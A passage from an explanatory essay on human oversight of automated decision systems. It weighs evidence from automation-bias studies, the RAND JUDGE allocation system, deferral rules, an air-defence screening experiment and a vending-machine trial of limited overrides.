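| The system will operate only in the conditions it was built for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon's medical chatbot missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists became much less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions |
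| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that predicted reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers to the UK exams regulator had no power to change its 2020 grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system before two fatal crashes |
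| Operators have adequate means to override | Polish job-centre advisers had heavy workloads, and some managers forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse antidepressants when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM relied on doctors to catch unsafe cancer treatments suggested by Watson |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country lacked training in a tool for assessing domestic violence |
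| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Operators have suitable intentions | Australian officials had targets for issuing automated welfare debts, which discouraged proper review |

The EDPS picked these cases because oversight failed, so they can't show how often it does. Defenders of human override would also say that in several of them the operators had no real chance to override the system. The exam regulator's advisers lacked the authority, some of the Polish advisers had it but their managers discouraged or forbade its use, and the Australian officials had reason to hurry. The EDPS still supports human oversight, provided that operators have the means to intervene, the information they need, real freedom to override and intentions that fit the role. Where operators rely heavily on a system's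 recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself.

### Did the operators have anything to add?

Defenders can also point out that in many of the experiments, people knew nothing that the machine didn't, so overriding it could only add noise. Sele and Chugunova's participants saw the same nine facts as the model. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI only information that the participants could also see.

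Suppose that students with a certain profile are equally likely to finish at the 40th, 60th or 80th percentile. If the model predicts 60 for all of them, it will be wrong by 13.3 percentiles on average. Someone who changes the prediction to 70 will be wrong by 30, 10 or 10, which averages 16.7, and changing it to 50 gives the same average. The model makes a large error for the students who finish at 40 or 80, but nothing in the profile distinguishes them from those who finish at 60, so a person who has only the profile can't tell which predictions to override.

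Hullman, Kale and Hartline make a broader complaint of this kind in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024). As Berger and colleagues summarise it, some studies give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer, so conclusions about human bias are too pessimistic.

The reply greatly weakens Sele and Chugunova's finding about large errors. It also means their experiment is a poor guide to dispatchers who know things the computer doesn't. But its claim that people with the same information can add only noise goes too far, because this is true only if the machine already makes the best possible use of that information. In the bird-classification experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did better than either alone.

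The reply also cannot explain the automation bias experiments, in which people had what they needed to do better than the machine and mostly did not use it. Skitka's students could see gauges they knew were more reliable than the aid, and they still followed most of its false instructions. The pilots had five other ways to check for a fire. In the EDPS's radiology example, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms that they could examine for themselves. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the supposed AI was wrong, and experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

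The reply also creates a problem for anyone who wants operators to have the last word everywhere. It implies that overrides will tend to reduce accuracy wherever operators have neither extra information nor a better way of using the information they share with the machine. In those jobs, the case for a right to override has to rest on accountability or dignity instead.

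## The case for letting the system choose what people review

Defenders and critics of override mostly argue about a person who reviews every decision. The third view is that an organisation should allocate human attention as carefully as it allocates ambulances or aircraft, and that a computer can help it do so. People's time is limited too, and the time they spend confirming the computer's correct decisions leaves less for reviewing the wrong ones.

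### JUDGE

An early version of this idea came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. *JUDGE* (Miller, Kaplan and Edwards, 1967) studied the centre that handled ground troops' requests for air strikes. Its officers decided how many aircraft to send to each target and how many to hold back for more important requests that might come later. The troops were supposed to give each request a priority number, but they nearly always chose the highest priority, which made the numbers meaningless.

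JUDGE, short for Judged Utility Decision Generator, divided the decision between an expert and a computer. The expert judged only the value of destroying the target, relative to a standard target worth 100. For each number of aircraft it could send, the computer multiplied that value by the chance of destroying the target, then subtracted what those aircraft would probably be worth against later targets. It sent the number with the highest result.

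Suppose a target is worth 120, and two aircraft have a 50% chance of destroying it while four have a 75% chance. The expected gains are 60 and 90. If each pair of aircraft would be worth 40 against later targets, sending two leaves a net gain of 20 and sending four leaves 10, so JUDGE sends two. Near the end of the period, with few requests still to come, a pair might be worth only 20. The net gains are then 40 and 50, so JUDGE sends four. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers make a similar trade-off in their heads when they hold back an area's last vehicle.

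The computer needed a forecast of how many requests would arrive, but the forecast did not have to be very accurate. In a simulation with six requests an hour, JUDGE with a forecast of twelve still achieved 91% of the value it would have with the correct forecast.

Miller and colleagues first tried JUDGE on 17 Air Force officers in a single three-hour session. JUDGE performed much better than the officers when they chose the number of aircraft themselves. One of the researchers also took the test and got results similar to the officers', despite knowing the targets and scoring rules in advance.

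In a later, longer laboratory test, reported in *JUDGE* (Miller, Kaplan and Edwards, 1969), 14 army cadets worked two hours a day for eight weeks on a simulated battle. The battle had four six-hour periods, each with 52 to 68 targets, and the cadets went through every period twice in each of two modes. In JUDGE mode, they marked each target's value on a scale and the computer chose the number of aircraft. In the comparison mode, a simplified version of existing practice, they also saw a graph of how effective different numbers of aircraft would be, and chose the number themselves.

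The score for each target was the value that the same cadet had given it in JUDGE mode, multiplied by the chance of destroying it. JUDGE achieved about 95% of the score of a perfect dispatcher who knew every target in advance. The cadets achieved 73%, and a crude rule that sent four aircraft to every target until the aircraft ran out achieved 61%. Miller and colleagues preferred a scale on which the crude rule scores 0% and the perfect dispatcher 100%. They put JUDGE at 90% on this scale and the cadets at 40%, although the results in their table average about 88% and 30%.

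In a further test, the cadets received their own values as numbers and only had to choose how many aircraft to send. This closed about 40% of the gap between them and JUDGE. Miller and colleagues concluded that most of JUDGE's advantage came from handing the calculation to a computer. By then, the cadets had also received extra training in how the scoring worked, which may explain some of their improvement.

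They also valued targets more consistently than they assigned aircraft to them. When they saw the same targets again, their two sets of values had an average correlation of about 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the numbers of aircraft they sent.

The scoring favoured JUDGE because it rewarded whatever best served the values the cadets had given JUDGE. If a cadet sent extra aircraft for a reason those values didn't reflect, that counted as a mistake. Miller and colleagues had already accepted that they couldn't work out the right values from an outside standard such as winning the war, and they called systems of this kind "self-validating". The experiment is good evidence that a computer can turn people's values into dispatches better than they can themselves, but not that those dispatches were right.

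JUDGE also didn't reduce the number of cases people looked at. The cadets had to use their expertise to value every target, and JUDGE did the calculation.

### When to pass a case to a person

Modern deferral rules go further by choosing which cases people see. In the methods that Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, take as their starting point, a trained model decides whether to hand a whole case to a person. A simple version of the rule is to hand it over if

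(chance the person is right − chance the computer is right) × cost of a mistake > cost of the person's time.

An organisation would have to estimate both chances from its records of similar cases. In the invented example below, the penalty is 100 points for sending the ambulance to the wrong patient and 5 for using a dispatcher's attention.

| Type of case | Computer right | Dispatcher right | Gain from asking | Who decides |
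|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores far apart | 95% | 90% | −5 | Computer |
| Scores close, but the calls differ in ways a person can hear | 60% | 75% | 15 | Dispatcher |
| Scores close and patients very alike | 55% | 57% | 2 | Computer |
| Scores fairly far apart, but a kind of call the computer often misjudges | 80% | 92% | 12 | Dispatcher |

The computer is least reliable when the patients are very alike, but the dispatcher would hardly do better, so asking isn't worth 5 points. The computer is much more reliable on the calls in the last row, yet these still go to the dispatcher. A rule that referred only the calls where the computer was least certain would wrongly send the dispatcher the first group and leave the second to the computer.

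Whether a case deserves a person's time also depends on what else is waiting. If the dispatcher has time for only one of two cases, reviewing one means losing the gain from reviewing the other. JUDGE treated aircraft in the same way. As the queue grows, the rule should therefore become stricter about which cases it selects for review.

### What makes an answer worth asking for

Tan and colleagues apply this reasoning within a single case. Many decisions depend on several factors, and an AI can score all of them cheaply while a person has time for only a few. Their question is which factors to ask the person about, if the aim is to predict the final outcome with as little squared error as possible. Their answer for a single factor takes four steps:

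1. Use past cases to predict the person's score on the factor from the AI's scores.
2. Subtract this prediction from the person's actual score. The remainder is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores don't explain.
3. Predict the outcome from the AI's scores plus this remainder, multiplied by a weight, β. If these relationships are linear, the AI's contribution to the prediction is the same whichever factor the person is asked about, because the remainder is uncorrelated with the AI's scores.
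4. The value of asking is therefore the variation that the weighted remainder adds to the prediction, which is β² × the variance of the remainder. The average squared error falls by exactly this amount.

The first term, β², measures how relevant the factor is to the outcome. The second measures how much human judgements vary in ways the AI can't account for. If either is close to zero, asking a person for their judgement has little value.

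This is why a large gap between AI and human scores can be harmless. Suppose that reviewers rate the clarity of three papers at 3, 5 and 7, while the AI rates them at 5, 7 and 9. The AI's scores are always two points too high, so subtracting two gives the reviewers' scores exactly. The remainder is zero for every paper, so asking the reviewers would add no information.

Now suppose the reviewers rate the same papers' rigour at 4, 6 and 8, while the AI gives all three a 6. The average gap is smaller, at 1.3 points, but the AI's scores don't indicate which paper is the most rigorous. The remainders are −2, 0 and 2, with a variance of about 2.7. If β is 0.5, asking about rigour reduces the average squared error by 0.25 × 2.7, or about 0.7.

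The argument works only while the gap stays constant. The two-point correction comes from past cases, and an update to the AI could make the correction wrong without anyone noticing.

### Three questions instead of ten

Tan and colleagues tested their formula on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and reproducibility, and three inexpensive language models scored each paper on all ten. A language model also read the existing reviews and extracted what the reviewers had thought about each aspect, so no reviewers took part in the test itself. The aim was to predict the average score out of 10 that a paper's reviewers had given it.

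The predictions were off by 0.71 points on average when they used only the scores from GPT-5-mini, one of the three models, and by 0.481 when they used only human judgements on all ten aspects. Combining GPT-5-mini's scores with human judgements on the three aspects the formula picked reduced the error to 0.475. With the other two language models, the error using three aspects was within 0.013 points of the error using all ten.

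The choice of aspects mattered. With GPT-5-mini, picking three at random gave an error of 0.551, and picking the three on which the AI and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree most was hardly better, at 0.545. This fits the argument about constant gaps, because disagreement is a poor guide to how much a person's answer would add.

The formula picked the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was and how significant it was. A fixed checklist would have done just as well, so the test is better evidence for asking people about the right things than for letting a system choose afresh in each case. Choosing afresh may still help when the AI's weaknesses depend on the type of case. In a simulation of that situation, a rule that adapted to each case had an average squared error of 3.8, compared with 4.6 for the best fixed pair of questions.

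The results probably overstate the method's benefit, because the human judgements came from the same reviews as the scores. Tan and colleagues therefore also used one reviewer's judgements to predict the scores of the paper's other reviewers. Judgements on three aspects still gave at least 89% of the improvement over the AI alone that judgements on all ten gave, but even all ten reduced the error by only 0.016 to 0.043 points. It is also unclear how much time the method would save, since a reviewer with three questions to answer still has to read the paper.

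### Learning where to spend a review budget

The formula relies on past cases in which people judged every factor, and an organisation that has just installed an AI system may not have any. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a way to distribute a fixed number of human answers while finding out where the AI is reliable. In its main example, a survey, an AI predicts how people will answer each question, and the organisation corrects the estimated average answer by asking some real people.

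The system should ask more people about a question when their answers vary more in ways the AI's predictions don't explain. This unexplained variance is much the same quantity as in Tan's formula. If it is A and n people have answered, the average squared error is A/n, and one more answer reduces the error by about A/n². Ye and colleagues give the example of two questions with variances of 4 and 1 and ten answers each. The next answer should go to the first question, where it would reduce the error by about 0.04, compared with about 0.01 for the second. An extra answer helps both equally once the first question has twice as many answers as the second. In general, the ideal number of answers is proportional to the square root of A, adjusted for the importance of each question and the cost of an answer.

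Nobody knows A at the start, so the method first collects a few answers to every question (three in the experiments) to make a rough estimate. It then adds an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for questions with fewer answers, and collects the next answer on the question where it would help most if A were that high. It updates its estimates after each answer. The allowance keeps any question from dropping out altogether. Without it, a hard question might get very little further attention because the first three people happened to match the AI's predictions.

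In simulations with 100 questions, Ye and colleagues' method needed 18% to 23% fewer answers to be as accurate as spreading answers evenly across the questions. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. Spreading answers evenly was more accurate with fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question.

They trace this mainly to questions with only two possible answers. If most of the first few people happen to choose the same answer, the question looks easy, so the method asks fewer people about it and is slow to correct the mistake. An organisation with a small review budget may therefore do better to spread it evenly across questions.

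The method estimates averages, so it can't pick out individual cases for review. An ambulance service might use a similar method to decide how many dispatches to audit for each type of call, but it would still need a deferral rule to decide which calls a dispatcher should handle.

### Errors that nobody suspects

Those misleading early answers illustrate the main objection to letting a system choose what people review. A deferral rule sends people the cases where past experience suggests they will do better than the computer. It can't flag an error if nothing in the computer's data or track record suggests one.

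Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were already looking at reports with low risk scores, so they noticed many scores that were too low. If the county had let the computer close low-scoring cases by itself, the fault that lowered the scores would also have kept those cases from the workers who could spot it. The same problem arises when people know something that the computer has no record of, because it can't refer a case to them for that reason.

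Tan and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody asks a person about a factor, the AI's mistakes on it can go unnoticed, and that an AI tends to repeat its mistakes across many cases. Their formula also leaves out rare concerns. Fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics, so the human judgements on it hardly varied and the formula never chose it as a question, even though an ethical problem could be the most important thing about a paper.

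One remedy is to require a human judgement on certain factors whatever the formula recommends. In the peer-review data, always asking about ethics used up one of the available questions but otherwise barely affected accuracy. This only helps with dangers people have already thought of. For the rest, Tan and colleagues recommend a full human review of a random sample of cases.

Suppose a computer decides 10,000 cases a month by itself and gets 200 of them wrong. Reviewing 100 cases at random would find two errors on average and miss the other 198. The review would still have an 87% chance of finding at least one error, and after a few months the organisation could estimate the error rate fairly well and perhaps identify what was causing the errors. A fault that affected only one case a month would have a 1% chance of being found each month. Random checks are therefore good at revealing common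 faults but much less useful where a single rare mistake would be a disaster.

They also keep the deferral rule up to date. If reviewers see only the cases the rule sends them, the organisation can't find out how reviewers would have decided the other cases, or whether the computer has become less reliable on them.

Most random checks are a waste of time by the rule's estimates, because they fall on cases where a person seems to have little to add. An organisation has to reserve time for them in advance and protect it when the queue is long. The quality of the checks also depends on the reviewers' judgement, which automation bias can affect, so Tan and colleagues suggest recording that judgement before showing reviewers the AI's reasoning.

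Even with these safeguards, their design leaves every consequential decision to a qualified person, who can see which factors no human has judged and can order a full review. This gives people another chance to notice errors that nobody suspected, but someone has to find the time to look at every case.

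## Whether operators can use information the computer lacks

Sele and Chugunova's participants had no information that their statistical model lacked, so their poor overrides can't show how much such information would help. A fairer test would give operators a relevant fact that the computer doesn't use, then check whether they notice it, act on it and keep acting on it when they are busy. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) ran such a test for the US Army in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*. The Army was planning to make aircraft identification in its Hawk missile system more automatic, as it already was in the Patriot.

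### Four cues for the computer and a fifth for the operator

Twenty-four recruits from schools and universities in northern Virginia each spent three two-hour sessions operating a simulated air-defence post. Aircraft appeared at the top of a radar screen and took about a minute to come within range, by which time the operator had to decide whether to shoot. Half the aircraft were hostile. Operators earned six cents for each correct decision, so shooting down a friendly aircraft cost them as much as letting a hostile one through.

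The computer classified each aircraft by its altitude, its radio frequency, its reply to an electronic identity check and whether it was flying along a route meant for friendly pilots. Each of these cues was right 60% of the time. A fifth cue, the side of the screen the aircraft was on, was right 76% of the time, but the computer didn't use it. Operators knew from the instructions that there was an enemy airbase beyond the top left of the screen and a friendly one beyond the top right, but they had to learn how reliable an aircraft's position was as a cue by seeing which of their decisions turned out wrong.

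The best way to combine the cues is to multiply their odds. A cue that is right 60% of the time favours its answer by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Each further cue multiplies the odds by 1.5 if it agrees and divides them by 1.5 if it disagrees. Four cues in agreement therefore give odds of about 5.1 to 1, three against one give 2.25 to 1, and two against two give even odds. The fifth cue gives odds of 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1. That outweighs three cues against one but not four in agreement, so an operator should follow the fifth cue unless all four others disagree with it.

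| The computer's four cues | The fifth cue | Share of aircraft | Computer alone is right | Best decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or three on one side | Agrees with them | 40% | 89% | 89% |
| All four on one side | Disagrees | 5% | 62% | 62% |
| Three against one | Disagrees with the three | 20% | 42% | 58% |
| Two against two | Points either way | 35% | 50% | 76% |

Across all aircraft, the computer alone would be right 64.8% of the time, and an operator who made the best use of all five cues would be right 77.2% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the difference comes from aircraft on which the computer's cues split evenly. The fifth cue, the side of the screen, is so much better than the others that an operator who used it alone would be right 76% of the time.

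Operators worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, the screen showed every aircraft as unknown and the operator identified them all. In the override condition, the computer labelled every aircraft as friendly or hostile, and the operator could reverse any label. When the cues split evenly, the computer chose a label at random. Operators knew that some labels were guesses, but the screen didn't show which. In the screening condition, the computer marked aircraft with evenly split cues "U" for unknown, left those to the operator, and labelled the rest. The operator could reverse these labels too.

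Each arrangement ran at low and high load. At low load, a new aircraft appeared every 11 seconds and six were on the screen at once. At high load, one appeared every 4 seconds and 15 were on the screen. Chinnis and colleagues concentrated on the evenly split aircraft, where the computer most needed help. They counted a decision as optimal if it followed the fifth cue, even if it turned out to be wrong.

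| Optimal decisions on evenly split aircraft | Manual | Override | Screening | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 74.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 50% |
| High load | 61.3% | 64.5% | 70.9% | 50% |

Operators beat the computer's 50% in every arrangement and at both speeds, by far more than chance would explain. The computer's cues were no help with these aircraft, so the operators must have learned to use the fifth cue, though some learned it much better than others. Over all six conditions, the best operator made the optimal decision 91% of the time and the weakest 56%. Even at the slower speed, operators went against the best available cue in more than a quarter of these cases on average.

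Chinnis and colleagues concluded that at low load, every arrangement that included a person performed better than the computer alone. This holds for the evenly split aircraft, but operators could also have changed correct labels to wrong ones among the other 65%. Under override at low load, the improvement on evenly split aircraft was equivalent to about 3.9 percentage points of overall accuracy. Operators would have cancelled that gain if they had made a net 6% of the computer's decisions on the other aircraft wrong.

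### Why screening held up when the pace rose

At low load, performance under the three arrangements was too close to tell apart. Speeding up the aircraft lowered performance by 13 points in the manual condition and 7 under override, but only by about 1 under screening, a drop that could easily have been chance.

The time available for each aircraft explains most of this pattern. Under manual control, operators had to consider every aircraft, so at high load they had 4 seconds for each. Under override they were hardly better off, because any label might be a guess and they could find the guesses only by checking the cues themselves. Under screening, the computer marked about 35% of aircraft as unknown, so at high load a marked aircraft appeared about every 11.6 seconds. Operators had handled every aircraft at close to that pace at low load, and they did about as well under screening.

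Screening at low load gave operators almost 32 seconds for each marked aircraft, yet they did no better than with 11 or 12 seconds. A lack of time therefore probably wasn't why they went against the fifth cue in the remaining cases. Some may never have realised how good the cue was. Screening also seems only to raise the arrival rate at which operators become overloaded. If an aircraft had appeared every 1.4 seconds, a marked one would have come up every 4 seconds, and performance might have fallen as it did under the other arrangements.

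The experiment is often most useful for comparing screening with override, because many real systems offer one or the other, but its evidence is weakest on that comparison. Screening clearly beat manual control at high load (p = 0.005), but chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as its lead over override about 7% of the time (p = 0.074). Of the 24 operators, 13 did better with screening, seven did better with override and four did equally well. Two of the operators accounted for more than half of the average difference.

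Chinnis and colleagues also compared the two conditions that had deteriorated with the other four in a single test. The difference was highly significant, but they ran the test after seeing which conditions had deteriorated, and it combined override with manual control. They described their results as tentative.

The lead was also small in practical terms. The fifth cue was wrong 24% of the time, so some of the extra decisions that followed it were wrong too. At high load, operators were right on about 61% of evenly split aircraft with screening and 58% with override. These were about a third of all aircraft, so screening led to just over one extra correct decision in every 100.

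The comparison also does not isolate the effect of giving operators less authority, because they could reverse any label under both arrangements. The difference was that screening marked the evenly split aircraft as unknown, while the override system displayed a random guess as though it were a real judgement. An override system that marked its guesses might have done as well as screening.

### The cases that screening didn't mark

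The computer also failed to mark "U" on some aircraft that needed attention. On about 20% of aircraft, three of the computer's cues pointed one way while the fourth and fifth cues pointed the other. The computer had a clear majority among its own cues, so it labelled these aircraft without a "U". The operator should have reversed the label, because the fifth cue was right in 58% of these cases.

An operator who handled every marked aircraft perfectly and left the rest alone would have been right 73.8% of the time. The best possible result was 77.2%, but reaching it would have required checking the unmarked aircraft too, which screening was supposed to make unnecessary.

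*Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance*, by Adelman, Cohen and colleagues, reports a later experiment by a team that included all three of the original researchers. Directing operators' attention to the cases where the computer most needed help worked as intended for those cases. But on less critical cases that still needed their attention, operators did worse than they did with a display that let them choose where to look. An evaluation that scores only the cases the computer passes on can miss this drawback of screening.

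### Free and limited overrides at a vending-machine company

The air-defence experiment used recruits and an artificial cue. Four decades later, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested overrides by people who already did the job. They worked with a large Chinese retailer that sells some 4,000 products through more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An algorithm decides how much of each product a machine should receive, but workers may have information about a location that the algorithm lacks.

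The trial assigned each of 553 workers to one of three rules. The first group couldn't override the algorithm, and the second could override it freely. The third could make at most two downward overrides per machine, meaning changes that reduced the amount of a product below what the algorithm had set.

Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28%, about two thirds as much, without harming sales. Whether free overrides cost the company money overall depends on how expensive the extra stock was to hold, but a limit of two looks better either way.

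Zhao and colleagues found that workers with a limit picked better products to override, a process they call selective filtering. They checked this by estimating local average treatment effects, which here means the effect of overriding in cases where the rule a worker was under changed whether they overrode. If the limit had only reduced the number of overrides, sales should have fallen by about two thirds as much as with unlimited overrides, or 0.8%.

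The trial is good evidence that workers could improve on the algorithm's decisions, because the company could reduce its stock without losing sales only if somebody could tell which products the algorithm was oversupplying. It is less clear what the workers knew. They may have had private information about particular locations, or they may have noticed a general tendency in the algorithm that an engineer could have corrected. The gains suggest private information, because they were largest for experienced workers and for products whose sales were still growing, where past sales are a poorer guide to demand. But the gains were also larger for products on which workers had stronger incentives, so effort may explain some of the effect.

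### Where else overrides have added information

A car-parts retailer saw a similar pattern in an experiment. When its merchants could override a data-driven tool for choosing stock, their changes reduced profit by 5.77% overall. The changes increased profit on products in the growth stage but reduced it on mature and declining ones. The two trials suggest that people's knowledge is most useful where the algorithm has little relevant history. In both, people who could override the algorithm without restriction also did so where their knowledge was less useful.

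Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, looked for private information more directly. They studied a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits, beyond what the recommendations achieved, when they collected and used more "soft" information, which doesn't fit easily into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. This was not an experiment, so officers who gathered more information may also have been better at the job in other ways. Still, the result is what we would expect if the information mattered.

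Operators who have information the computer lacks don't necessarily make better decisions. Bail judges can question a defendant and hear arguments that an algorithm has no record of. Yet *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* finds that when judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of those studied did worse than it and 10% did better. Most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The study estimated this indirectly because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release. If its estimates are right, a blanket rule allowing or forbidding overrides would be wrong for some judges.

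### Why a limit can make people choose better

An operator limited to two overrides cannot change a third order, so it makes sense to save them for the orders where a change would do the most good.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work this out mathematically for a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of decisions. The caseworker should override now only if the gain is at least as large as the amount the override would be expected to add if saved for later. They write this threshold as

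V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total benefit the caseworker can expect, τ is the number of decisions left, including the current one, and k is the number of overrides left. The first term is the value of future decisions if the caseworker saves the override, and the second is their value if the caseworker uses it.

Suppose an override would be useless in half of all cases, and in the other half its gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The average gain is then 2.5. A caseworker with two decisions left and one override should use it on the first only if the gain is at least 2.5, the average gain from saving it. The threshold rises to 3.9 with three decisions left and 4.8 with four, because the caseworker has more chances to find a good use for the override later.

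How often a caseworker should override depends on how the gains are distributed across cases. The caseworker should override early if most useful overrides bring similar gains, since there is little reason to wait, but hold back if a few cases matter far more than the others. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same amount doesn't change the best override rate, because it scales the value of waiting and the value of acting equally. An organisation therefore can't conclude from a low override rate that its operators have little to contribute, since they may be saving their overrides for the cases that matter most.

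This theory doesn't fully explain the vending results. The caseworker in the model always knows how much good an override would do and never makes a harmful one, so a limit on overrides can only reduce the total benefit. For a limit to help, some of the overrides people would otherwise make must be harmful, and people must be able to tell their better overrides from their worse ones.

A worker might want to reduce the stock of six products, believing that every change would raise profit, when the real effects would be +8, +5, −1, −3, −4 and −6. Making all six changes would lose 1 point. If the worker is most confident about the first two, limiting them to two changes produces a gain of 13. If their confidence is unrelated to the real effects, two changes will lose a third of a point on average. In that case, the limit reduces the harm the worker does but doesn't make their judgement any more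 useful. The workers in the vending trial seem to have been closer to the first case.

Other limits can make decisions less accurate. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* reports an experiment in which people adjusted computer forecasts of demand for products that were sometimes on promotion. One group couldn't make small adjustments, which earlier research had found wasted effort and sometimes did harm. This stopped some unnecessary changes, but it also deterred useful ones and encouraged people to make changes that were too large. Their forecasts became less accurate. The experimenters advised another group to adjust forecasts only for promotions, but people often ignored the advice and accuracy didn't improve.

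Unlike a minimum size, a cap on the number of overrides doesn't force people to exaggerate small corrections. It could still tempt them to make their two permitted changes too large, so a company that introduces a cap should check the size of overrides as well as their number.

The period a limit covers also matters. In the vending trial, workers got a new allowance for each machine, so using it up on one didn't reduce what they had for the next. A weekly or yearly allowance could run out before later cases arrived. Pokharel and colleagues examined records from homelessness services in St Louis, where caseworkers can depart from the usual rule about who gets scarce transitional housing. The caseworkers made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year, and they shifted their exceptions towards whichever kind of housing had recent openings. Staffing and intake schedules might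 explain the timing, so it doesn't prove that the caseworkers were using up an allowance. But if they were, a family arriving late in the year could have had a worse chance than an identical family arriving early.

For the same reason, a strict cap would be a bad idea in ambulance dispatch. While a vending machine with too little stock loses only a few sales, a dispatcher who had used up their overrides on two earlier unusual patients would have to leave a third lying in the cold. Where a single missed exception can be fatal, a milder restriction makes more sense, such as having to give a reason or ask a supervisor, as the Allegheny child-welfare workers did.

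### Asking for the information instead of the decision

If people have useful information but don't combine it well with the computer's, they could supply the information and let the computer combine it. In the air-defence experiment, an operator could have told the computer which side of the screen each aircraft was on. A program that gave this cue its proper weight would have been right 77.2% of the time, better than the operators could have done by weighing the cues themselves. Chinnis and colleagues raised this possibility by asking when a person should serve merely as an additional "sensor" for the computer. JUDGE divided the work similarly in the 1960s, with officers valuing targets and the computer assigning aircraft.

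George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) recommends a similar arrangement for the car-parts retailer. Merchants would choose which products to carry, and the algorithm would use their choices to calculate how much to send to each shop. The merchants would then have more time to negotiate with suppliers and look for promising new products, which might also give them more private information to pass on.

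Taking workers' own forecasts into account may make an algorithm more acceptable to them. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a company that operates drinks vending machines. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice about which products to stock, but became more willing when it incorporated their forecasts.

To get missing information from operators, somebody has to know what to ask. A designer who knew that an aircraft's position mattered would add it to the program, since the radar already recorded it. Operators are most useful for facts that the software has no way to represent, like some of what Powell's truck dispatchers knew. Operators might be able to add ways to represent some of these facts themselves. In Adelman and colleagues' experiment, a tool for creating rules improved performance with every type of display,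 though by less than the researchers had expected.

Asking for information therefore works best for facts that come up often, such as a roadworks closure or a merchant's expectations for a new product. Operators still need to be able to override the system in unusual cases that no input field covers. If they keep overriding it for the same reason, the software probably needs a new field for that information.

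### What each view can claim

Those who favour giving operators the final decision can argue that operators do have useful information the computer lacks and can learn to use it quickly. The recruits worked out the value of the fifth cue within a few hours, although nobody had told them how reliable it was. The vending workers improved on an algorithm that a large company was already using. Banning overrides would have wasted useful knowledge in both cases. But the recruits' extra cue was much more reliable than any of the computer's, and it was on the screen the whole time. In most jobs, private information is patchier and harder to recognise.

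These results fit less well with the view that operators should be free to override whatever they like. Unrestricted overriding lost sales at the vending company, and the recruits' advantage under override shrank by about a third when the aircraft came faster. Defenders of overriding can no longer dismiss these concerns by saying that the critics' experiments gave people nothing to add. However, the limited overrides at the vending company count against the stronger claim that organisations shouldn't rely on overrides at all.

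The third view, that human attention should go where it helps most, has the most support, but the two studies support different versions of it. In the air-defence experiment the computer chose where operators should look, while in the vending trial the workers chose. The first approach suits a fast-moving queue in which the computer can detect when its evidence is inconclusive. The second can catch mistakes that the computer's data give no sign of, if people have time to look for them and can judge which of their objections are strongest.

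An allocation system could have the computer refer the cases it can't settle to the operator, and also let the operator override a small number of its other decisions. In the air-defence task, this would have given operators a reason to look for the 20% of aircraft where the fifth cue should have outweighed a three-to-one majority of the other cues. But with one aircraft every 4 seconds, they might not have found them.

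## How much automation leaves an operator able to step in

Having the computer do more of the work helped when aircraft arrived too fast for the air-defence operators to check them all. But operators who do less may know less about what is going on, so they may not notice when the computer fails or may be unable to take over, as Bainbridge warned. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

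Requiring a person to approve every decision doesn't guarantee that they have situation awareness. A dispatcher could approve every ambulance assignment and still have little idea where the ambulances are. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as "out-of-the-loop" work, alongside monitoring.

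### Which part of the job to automate

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a simulated control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task under different arrangements, with each function assigned to the person, the computer or both. The experiment also measured how well people recovered when the automation failed, which happened several times.

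Automating the last function, carrying out the chosen option, helped performance most while the automation worked. But when it failed, people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well. A dispatch centre might face the same problem: having a computer send the ambulances would save a little time on every call, but staff would be out of practice at sending them when the computer failed.

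Automating the choice between options reduced operators' workload and improved their situation awareness, but performance was only slightly better. Operators may have used the attention they saved to follow what was happening. Performance was significantly worse when the operator and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

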